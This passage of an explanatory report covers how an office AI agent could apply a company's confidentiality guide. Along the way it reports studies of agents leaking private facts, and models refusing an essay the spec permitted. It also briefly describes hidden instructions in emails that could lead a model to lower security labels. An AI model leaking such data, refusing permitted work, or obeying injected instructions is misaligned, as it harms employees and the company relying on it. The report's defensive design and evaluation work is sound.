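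Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't stop label creep and that agents also need a safe way to lower labels. Their simulation can't really test the second point, because its labels could only rise. It also used no language model and counted every call under a sensitive label as a loss, even if the call would have been allowed. The advice about separating tools is still easy to follow. The manufacturer could let one agent read personnel files and contracts, and keep both away from the agent that writes shift updates.

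### Tracking which sources a passage used

Costa and colleagues' labelling system, FIDES, lets a single agent handle restricted data without reading it. FIDES can label each field of a record separately. When a field has a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable, a named container whose contents the agent doesn't see, so the conversation keeps its lower label. The agent can, for example, tell the software to put the variable's contents into a message to payroll, and ordinary code checks that payroll may receive them.

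If the agent needs to know something about the hidden data, it can ask a second, isolated model that has no tools. The software can restrict that model to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. A company could decide that a yes-or-no answer about a restricted record is safe to use because it carries so little information. This works well for "Is the machinist off on Thursday?" but would be a serious mistake for "Is the north plant closing?", because the answer to that question reveals the whole secret.

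In tests where FIDES and a simpler agent both had to obey fixed security rules, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. This shows that strict labels reduce an agent's usefulness less when it can keep restricted data out of its conversation. The tests covered hostile instructions hidden in the data, not everyday discretion.

Another approach drops the labels of sources that made no difference to the text. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first let the model write an answer from all its sources. They then look for a less restricted subset from which the model would have been almost as likely to write the same thing. If they find one, the model writes the answer again from that subset alone, and the new answer gets the subset's label. The new answer can't copy anything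 from the removed sources, because the model doesn't see them the second time.

On conversations between an agent and its tools, this gave a less restrictive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. But Siddiqui and colleagues assume that every source already has the right label. They suggest giving unlabelled documents the strictest label, which would restrict nearly everything in an office where most mail has no label.

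Rewriting the answer takes time, so other methods try to measure directly which inputs the model used. *GIF* (June 2026) estimates how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can miss an input that decided the answer, because small changes hardly affect the output when the model is nearly certain. *Sightline* instead examines the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text, and learns from labelled examples when attention to an input means that the output used it.

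Xu and colleagues compared the two methods by measuring how often each ranked an input that the output used above one that it didn't. On the outputs that the models were most confident about, their own method did so 91% to 96% of the time, and the better version of GIF did so 63% to 75% of the time. They programmed the rival methods themselves, which could have put those methods at a disadvantage, but they ran all the methods under the same conditions. When set to miss only about 1% of the inputs that the output used, their method removed 44% to 66% of the labels from unused inputs. In a test with an agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%.

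Even perfect tracking would leave most of the creep if sources usually contribute something. In the open-source programs that Xu and colleagues studied, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. If an agent reads 20 sources for each summary, each source has a 5% chance of being restricted, and 13% of sources go unused, then removing every unnecessary label would reduce the share of restricted summaries from 64% to about 59%. Tracking may help an office agent more, because a search of company mail returns more irrelevant material than a programmer puts into a prompt. But a source can also affect a sentence without passing on anything sensitive, as when an agent takes only the time of a meeting from a secret agenda.

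If the manufacturer labels passages separately, one restricted source doesn't have to block the other passages. *SPA*, a design from August 2026, gives generated text the combined labels of its inputs but checks each item separately before displaying it.

### One update, labelled three ways

Suppose the machinist's supervisor asks the agent for an update that she can send to her team. The agent searches the company's files and writes four sentences:

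- The machinist is off on Thursday, and a colleague is covering his shift.
- The large meeting room isn't free on Friday morning.
- The machinist's chemotherapy ends on the 12th.
- The new drill bits cost $84 each, so please look after them.

The manufacturer could give the whole update the highest label on any source, label each sentence by the source it used, or ignore the sources and judge the finished sentences against the guide. The table shows what would happen to each sentence if each source label covered a whole file.

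| Sentence and source | Correct decision | Highest label | Label by source | Judge the text afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, from the absence record (Restricted) | Send | Withhold | Withhold | Send |
| Meeting room, from the management agenda (Held) | Send | Withhold | Withhold | Send |
| Chemotherapy, from team chat (no label) | Withhold | Withhold | Send | Withhold |
| Drill bits, from a supplier's contract (Restricted) | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Possibly send |

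A rule that gives an update the highest label among its sources tends to withhold too much. The agenda makes the whole update Held, so the managing director has to approve a message about shifts and drill bits. The rule also stops the sentence about chemotherapy only because the agent happened to use the agenda. If the agent had used only the team chat, the update would have had no label.

Labelling by source restricts some information too much here and some too little. The sentences about the shift and the meeting room inherit restrictions they don't need. Finer labels on the sources would fix that, as splitting the absence record did in the manufacturer's table. They wouldn't help with the chat message in which someone mentioned the treatment to colleagues, because nobody labelled it.

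Judging the text afresh gets those three sentences right, but it can get the fourth wrong. Under the guide, anyone can see a supplier's list prices but negotiated prices are restricted, and only the source shows which kind of price $84 is.

If a leak is nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal, as in the earlier examples, applying the highest label does the least harm in this case. Its harm score is 2, compared with 11 for labelling by source and 9 for judging afresh if the price gets out. That ranking depends on the mix of sentences. If 64 of a hundred updates inherited a restriction and few needed one, the highest label would cause many wrong refusals.

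*Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (Gelbard and Hamilton, 2025) offers some evidence of how well models judge a finished document without its sources. The researchers trained models on declassified government documents to predict their original classification level. The best model recognised just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. It was fairly small and trained on little data, the human markings it learned from were uncertain, and it had no classification guide, which they suggest supplying in future work. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what a current model with a good guide could do, but it is a reason to test such a model before relying on it.

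The manufacturer can label all four sentences correctly by giving the checking model the guide as well as each sentence's source. The model can then trace $84 to a contract and apply the guide's row for negotiated prices. It can also find the sick-leave dates in the absence record and confirm that the sentence about the shift doesn't reveal them. The federal contractor does something similar when he checks the guide and the portion marks in his sources.

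A model that can lower labels may do so by mistake, or because of an instruction hidden in an email. For Held sources, the company should therefore use ordinary code that always requires a manager's approval. This is practical only if the everyday agent rarely reads such files. If just 1% of its sources were Held, 18% of its 20-source summaries would need approval, so it is better to leave those files to a separate agent.

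The federal rule on databases offers a way to stop labels from building up over successive documents. If an update has inherited its label and nobody has checked that label against the guide, the software should mark it as provisional and prevent later documents from inheriting it. The update should list its original sources so that an agent writing the monthly report can consult those files and the guide.

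## Checking that the guide is applied consistently, and correcting it

The manufacturer's agent should give the payroll clerk the same answer about sick-leave dates on Monday and on Friday, however she words the question. Federal guides are meant to produce the same consistency, but auditors and historians who compared officials' decisions about the same information found that officials contradicted their colleagues and sometimes themselves.

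### One fact, two markings

In 2006 GAO examined 111 recently classified documents from five offices that work directly for the Secretary of Defense, and questioned the classification decisions in 29 (26%). In 16 documents, the auditors doubted that everything marked as classified met the criteria. In 10 they found similar information treated differently within the same document, and in 5 the stated reason for classification didn't seem to match the contents. A few documents had more than one problem.

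Three of the five offices replied, covering 17 of the 29 documents. In 13 of the 17, the auditors had asked whether all the Confidential or Secret information needed that protection. The offices conceded that the information in five documents was unclassified and that a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three others.

Inconsistent treatment is the easiest of these faults to look for. An auditor who finds the same fact marked Secret on page two and unclassified on page five can tell that something is wrong, even without knowing whether the fact deserves protection. Similarly, the manufacturer can search its agent's log for items that the agent sent to one supervisor but refused to send to another.

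The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified documents, has found many cases where officials released the same record twice with different parts blacked out. *Dubious Secrets* (Richelson, Burr and Blanton, 2003) describes a January 1987 email about Iran and Iraq that one member of the National Security Council staff reviewed twice in June 1994. He removed almost completely different words each time, and only three lines were missing from both versions. World events can't explain the difference, since he made both decisions in the same month. When the Archive pointed out the difference, he released the whole email.

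Other pairs involve different reviewers. A 1974 CIA report on terrorism included a joke about a plot against Santa Claus. One reviewer released the joke in 1997, and another withheld it in 1999. The National Security Archive (2019) later added a State Department memo on whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide. Officials released the whole memo in 2001. In 2003 a reviewer removed the last paragraph on national security grounds. In 2007 another reviewer restored that paragraph but cut a passage on the first page, and in 2012 the Clinton Presidential Library restored the first-page passage but cut the last paragraph.

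The Archive picks such cases because they are striking, so they can't show how often reviewers disagree. But the Rwanda memo does show how inconsistency does harm. The full text was already public in 2001, so the later cuts kept nothing secret, while anyone who received only a later copy was missing a paragraph. If an agent reveals the machinist's diagnosis once and refuses to discuss his shifts the next day, the company likewise suffers both a leak and a wrong refusal.

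### A common guide, or a core with annexes

Different guides can also cause inconsistency even when everyone follows them correctly. In January 2008 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) finished a review of the intelligence agencies' guides. Secrecy News' *U.S. Intelligence Agencies Rethink Classification Policy* (2008) quotes its finding that the guides showed "no common understanding of classification levels". The guides were also inconsistent about what counted as damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. ODNI planned to replace the agencies' separate guides with one for the whole intelligence community.

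That replacement didn't happen. In 2017 the Information Security Oversight Office was still recommending fewer agency-specific guides, and the Director of National Intelligence was asking six intelligence organisations for ways to classify less, according to ODNI's *DNI Supplemental Study*. The 2008 findings suggest that one reason was disagreement among the agencies about what the levels meant, since a common guide needs a single level in each row. Authority was probably another obstacle. The Department of Defense requires the official who signs a shared guide to have jurisdiction over every organisation it covers, and the intelligence agencies belong to several departments. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could merge its 65 guides because its leaders had authority over all of them.

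For programmes that cross organisations, the Department uses a core guide with annexes. A senior official signs the core, which covers the information that all the organisations share, and each organisation adds an annex for its own information. Authors must also look for other guides on similar subjects. Two organisations may protect similar information at different levels, but only if both responsible officials know about the difference and both guides address it.

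The manufacturer could put pay, sick leave, diagnoses and prices in the core and give each plant an annex. Suppose the south plant has an agreement that lets shift stewards see the overtime list. The row allowing this belongs in the south plant's annex, and the agent should check which plant the requester works at before using it. The row on site closures has to stay in the core, because if it were in one plant's annex, readers could infer that the plant might close.

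### Consistently applying a bad rule

Steven Aftergood, who wrote the report on the 2008 review, objected to the review's aim. He argued that consistency is at most a secondary virtue, and that it is better for people to apply a poorly justified secrecy rule inconsistently than consistently. For example, most intelligence budgets were automatically classified, but the State Department's intelligence bureau published its own, which was $59.8 million for 313 staff in the 2009 request. The Energy Department's intelligence office had also published its budget for more than a decade, but stopped in 2004. Aftergood had heard that it stopped under pressure from the CIA. He feared that a uniform rule would push the State Department into the same needless secrecy.

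His objection is stronger for an agent, because experienced staff quietly ignore a foolish rule where it would do harm. If the guide included the plant manager's row hiding failed inspections of a machine guard, some clerk would probably tell the machine's operators anyway, but a perfectly consistent agent never would.

But when clerks quietly work around a bad row, its author hears no complaints and leaves it in place, and new staff who don't know about the exception still follow it. Inconsistency is also a poor remedy when the row covers personal data, since a single lapse can reveal a diagnosis. The manufacturer can act on Aftergood's point by checking the reason for a row before measuring how reliably the agent follows it. It should drop any row that nobody can justify, however well the agent applies it.

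### Measuring agreement

For the rows that remain, the manufacturer can give two people, or two agents, the same items and compare their decisions. Suppose they judge 100 items, with these results:

| | Second shares | Second withholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shares | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First withholds | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 items, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each withheld 30% of the items at random, both would share 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and both would withhold 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. They would agree on 58% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually filled:

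kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the two scored about 0.5, which is much less reassuring than 80% agreement.

The difference between percent agreement and kappa matters most when sensitive items are rare, as they are in ordinary office mail. Suppose both people share the same 96 of 100 items, and each withholds two that the other shares. They agree on 96% of the items but on none of the ones to withhold, and kappa is slightly below zero.

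Agreement also can't show that either person is right. For that, the manufacturer needs a reference set, meaning a collection of cases that the owner of each row has already decided. The owner is the manager who approved the row, such as the personnel manager for diagnoses. Suppose the owners rule on the same 100 items:

| What the two people did | Items | Owner would withhold | Owner would share |
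|---|---|---|---|
| Both withheld | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Both shared | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| Split | 20 | 9 | 11 |

Comparing the two people's decisions would reveal only half of their 40 mistakes. They disagreed on 20 items, and one of them was wrong each time. On another 10 items, both made the same mistake, which accounts for the other 20 wrong decisions. The comparison would miss these, including four items that both people leaked.

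Two copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes because they had the same training. Running an agent twice on the same item is still worthwhile because it shows how much its decisions vary by chance, but the company shouldn't treat the second run as an independent check.

### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear rule

Disagreement also shows which rows need rewriting. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tried this on the then-current version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set two respectable values against each other. In one, a user about to address his board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing what he asks conflicts with giving the company sound advice.

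Twelve models answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Three judging models then checked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the whole Model Spec.

Most of the judges found fault with all five models' answers in 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. When the researchers read such cases, they found some rules that contradicted each other. For instance, the Model Spec included instructions to assume that users mean well and to avoid providing dangerous information, but it did not specify what to do when a researcher might have a good reason to ask for such information.

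Disagreement between models only helps choose which cases to read first. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one answer passed in about 90% of cases, and models can differ because one is less capable or was trained differently. The method also misses rules that every model breaks in the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues read the Model Spec as permitting it. Detecting a shared error like this would require a reference ruling to compare the answers with.

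The judges often disagreed with each other too. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 36%. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, compared with a little over 50% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. One dispute was over a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omissions made it inaccurate. The Model Spec required factual accuracy but didn't specify whether an omission could break that rule.

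The manufacturer can look for similar gaps by having several models apply its table to the same hard-to-classify requests. For example, someone might ask when the machinist is due back. Some models would treat that as a question about shifts, which anyone may ask, while others would treat the return date as part of his sick-leave dates. From that disagreement, the personnel manager would learn that the row needs another line. Only she can write it, because a vote among the models would not be a company decision.

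### People disagree about privacy

Two managers could also answer the same question differently because they hold different views about privacy. *Say Something Else* notes that Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that people often disagree about what violates privacy, depending on their experiences and preferences. AgentCIScope and CIMemories avoid such disputes by keeping only the labels on which their three imagined judges agreed. That gives clean labels but leaves out the disputed cases where a company most needs a rule.

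If managers disagree because they read a row of the guide differently, the owner can reword it. Rewording won't help when they agree on what the row means but one of them thinks it is wrong. The owner then has to decide, preferably after hearing from the employees whose information the row covers, and the agent should follow that decision even though some staff disagree with it.

Human judges are particularly hard to replace when checking whether an agent withholds too much. In *Say Something Else*, three judging models agreed closely on how much private information had leaked, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.82, but their alpha was only 0.61 on whether the reply was useful. A company that relies on models to grade its agent will therefore have more reliable figures for leaks than for unhelpful answers, and should have staff check more of the usefulness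 grades.

### Prompts, partners and longer conversations

An agent can also become less reliable when the guide stays the same but the agent's circumstances change. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested this in conversations between two agents, using the invented people from CIMemories. The sender knows one person's private facts and has a task, such as negotiating with a landlord. The receiver plays the landlord and has personal facts of its own. The researchers combined seven senders with five receivers and varied the instructions. For a smaller set of models, they also compared one-turn conversations with six-turn ones.

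Leakage here is the share of inappropriate facts that the sender disclosed in full:

| What changed | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Sender model | From 0.9% to 4.0%, on average |
| Receiver model | From 2.3% to 2.6%, on average |
| Instruction to protect sensitive information | Fell by about 61%, on average |
| Instruction to use all available information | Rose by 39%, on average |
| Six turns instead of one, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Rose from about 1.6% to 4.9% |
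| Six turns instead of one, Llama-3.1-8B | Stayed below 1% |

The 61% figure looks too high, because the largest drop that the researchers list for any individual model was 2 percentage points. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. The privacy instruction hardly changed the share of necessary facts that the senders passed on. An instruction to use all available information raised that share by about 17% but also led to more leaks.

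Senders that passed on more of what the task needed also tended to leak more. Llama-3.1-8B leaked little, but it conveyed only about 26% of the necessary facts, compared with about 41% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Within the Qwen family, versions that reason before answering leaked more than those that don't, by less than half a percentage point. All the models are small or medium-sized open ones, and a small model also detected the disclosures, so a company using a stronger agent can't expect the same rates, though it can expect them to depend on the same factors.

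Agents can be inconsistent, like the official who censored the same email twice. Sharma and colleagues compared the opening messages of one-turn and six-turn conversations that used the same agents and instructions, and found that only about 10% of the leaked facts were the same. In AgentCIScope, by contrast, larger agents mostly leaked on the same tasks across repeated runs, though that test counted whole tasks instead of single facts. The manufacturer should find out which pattern its own agent follows, because an agent that leaks erratically needs every outgoing message checked.

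Tests should also continue past the first reply, with the tester asking the obvious next question, such as why the machinist is away. Follow-up questions weakened some approaches in *Say Something Else* much more than others, so a company that compares two versions of a row using only single messages could pick the wrong one.

### How federal agencies correct a guide

Federal practice has a procedure for each stage of correcting the faulty rows that testing identifies. At the first stage, the Department of Defense tells anyone who can't find the relevant guidance, or isn't sure they have read it correctly, to refer the material to the office that manages classification.

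If an official needs to rule quickly, she can issue interim guidance in a memorandum. It must use the same table format as a guide, carry her signature and go through the same checks for conflict with other guides. She then has a year to add it to the guide. Corrections to spelling or punctuation need no signature, but she must sign any change to which information the guide protects, at what level, for how long, or who may receive it.

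Staff who think a classification decision is wrong can formally challenge it. They made 721 challenges in fiscal 2017, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Agencies confirmed the classification in 638 cases, overturned it at least partly in 58 (8%), and closed 25 for administrative reasons. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the challenges, and the six largest intelligence agencies together accounted for three. The Federation of American Scientists calls 8% small but not negligible, and thinks challenges could do far more if agencies beyond the few that now use them encouraged their staff to make them.

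The low success rate doesn't show that 92% of the disputed decisions were right. By Leonard's account, the interagency appeals panel overrode agencies far more often. The panel hears different cases, mainly requests to declassify older records, but it also has members from several agencies. Staff rarely use the challenge procedure. There were 721 challenges and about 49 million derivative decisions that year, or one challenge for every 69,000 decisions. Nearly a quarter of agencies hadn't set up a formal procedure.

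The geospatial agency made each official with original classification authority responsible for particular rows of its merged guide, and gave users a quicker way to ask for a row to be changed or clarified. Someone who finds a row confusing can say so without accusing anyone of a wrong decision. The oversight office considered the whole effort a best practice.

Agencies must also review all their guides every five years. In the 2017 review, 21 agencies reviewed 2,865 guides, consolidated 533, wrote 14 new ones and cancelled 221 (nearly 8%) that staff could otherwise have kept using to classify documents. The next review was in fiscal 2022, as ODNI (2022) reported for its own guides.

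This isn't necessarily an improvement on fiscal 2008, when 67% of guides were overdue for an update, because a guide can be reviewed without being updated. The Department of Defense has authors put the new review date on the cover even if the text stays the same. To spread the work, the Department suggests reviewing 20% of the guides each year. Otherwise an official responsible for many guides may have to review them all at once and sign them without much thought.

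An updated guide also has to reach its users. In 2006, 17 defence organisations told GAO that they had more than 2,200 guides in total, but the Department's central library held only about 1,400. The library's staff couldn't say which were missing and had no power to demand new versions. GAO warned that people might be marking documents from outdated guides. An agent can avoid using an outdated guide if it reads one shared table each time instead of a copy pasted into its instructions.

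Inspections don't guarantee corrections either. Agencies had dealt with only 39% of the oversight office's findings when it made follow-up visits. A list of the AI agent's mistakes will likewise do little good unless a specific manager has to fix each one by a set date.

### A routine for the manufacturer's guide

The manufacturer can adapt these procedures to a table with about ten rows. The time limits below are starting points, and the manufacturer should adjust them once it knows how many questions the agent asks.

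| Event | Who decides | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds no row for a possibly sensitive item, or two rows conflict | Owner of the closest row | The agent holds the item and asks | One working day |
| The owner answers | The same owner | The answer becomes a temporary row | Lapses after 90 days unless she makes it permanent |
| An employee challenges a row | A manager who doesn't own the row | The row stays in force until the decision | Ten working days |
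| An owner wants to change a row | The owner, in writing | The agent takes the reference set for that row | Before the change takes effect |
| The model, its software or its general instructions change | All the owners | The agent takes the whole reference set | Before the switch |
| A row reaches its review date | Its owner | She renews, rewrites or deletes it | Once a year |

**Questions from the agent.** If the agent asked about 0.5% of its 3,000 daily drafts, managers would get 15 questions a day, or about 45 minutes' work at three minutes each. Temporary rows should soon reduce that number, because one answer about expected return dates also settles the next request. For urgent matters, the agent should immediately give the requester the owner's phone number. The owner should write her answer as a rule for that kind of item, with a reason, rather than just approve the one message. The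 90-day limit keeps hurried answers from becoming permanent policy.

Only the owner of a row in the guide may change what it protects or who may receive that information. A technician may correct the spelling, as in the Department of Defense, but the agent should then retake the tests for that row. A moved comma might change how a language model acts, even though it wouldn't affect a human reader, and the tests take only a few minutes.

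The machinist should be able to challenge the guide's row on sick-leave dates as easily as the payroll clerk can. Like the geospatial agency, the manufacturer should let staff ask for clarification without making a formal challenge. It should count both kinds of request. If nobody questions any row in a year, staff most likely don't know they can.

For each decision involving a protected item, the software should log the guide's version and row number, the model, the recipient's role, and whether the agent shared the item, withheld it or asked. The log should link to the draft instead of copying its text, because a log containing diagnoses would itself need protection. Entries about the closure row should go in a separate log that only the managing director can open.

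Every week, someone should read a sample of drafts that includes some where the agent withheld an item, some where it shared an item because a row in the guide allowed it, and some where it found no row covering the item. The last group is where the agent would miss a secret that the guide didn't anticipate. A purely random sample would waste most of the reviewer's time, because if 2% of the items are sensitive, 50 random items will contain only about one sensitive item.

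A reference set with twelve cases for each of nine rows would have 108 cases, which the owners could decide in about five and a half hours combined. About half the cases should be items that the agent must withhold from the person asking, and the rest items that the person needs. Some cases should include follow-up questions. If the company uses a past mistake as a worked example in the guide, it should remove that case from the reference set, because the agent would already have the answer.

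Even a perfect score on such a small set leaves a lot of doubt. An agent that leaks nothing in 50 sensitive cases could plausibly have a true leak rate of almost 6%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting through all 50. If 300 drafts a day involve a protected item, that would mean about 17 leaks a day. The weekly sample has to make up for the reference set's small size, and the company should add cases from the sample to the set.

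Before switching to a new model, the company should compare the two models' leaks and omissions separately. Suppose the old model leaks 4 of 100 sensitive items and omits 12 of 100 needed ones, while the new model leaks 6 and omits 3. The new model agrees with the owners on 95.5% of the cases, and the old one on 92%. But if a leak is nine times as harmful as an omission, the old model's errors cause 48 units of harm and the new model's cause 57. A difference of two leaks could easily be due to chance, so the technician should run the sensitive cases several times before anyone rejects the new model. The company should also repeat the tests every month, in case the supplier has changed the model without announcing it.

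Once a row's end date passes, the agent should treat the item as open without waiting for anyone. The row also needs a review date, when its owner must look at it again. If the owner misses that date, the row should stay in force, because information such as a diagnosis can still be sensitive, but the software should report the overdue row to the owner's superior.

Owners also change jobs. When a reorganisation gives a federal guide a new responsible official, she has to review and sign it herself. When the manufacturer's personnel manager leaves, her successor should likewise review and sign the rows. Until then, the software should send the agent's questions to a named deputy, since otherwise they will go to a mailbox that nobody reads.
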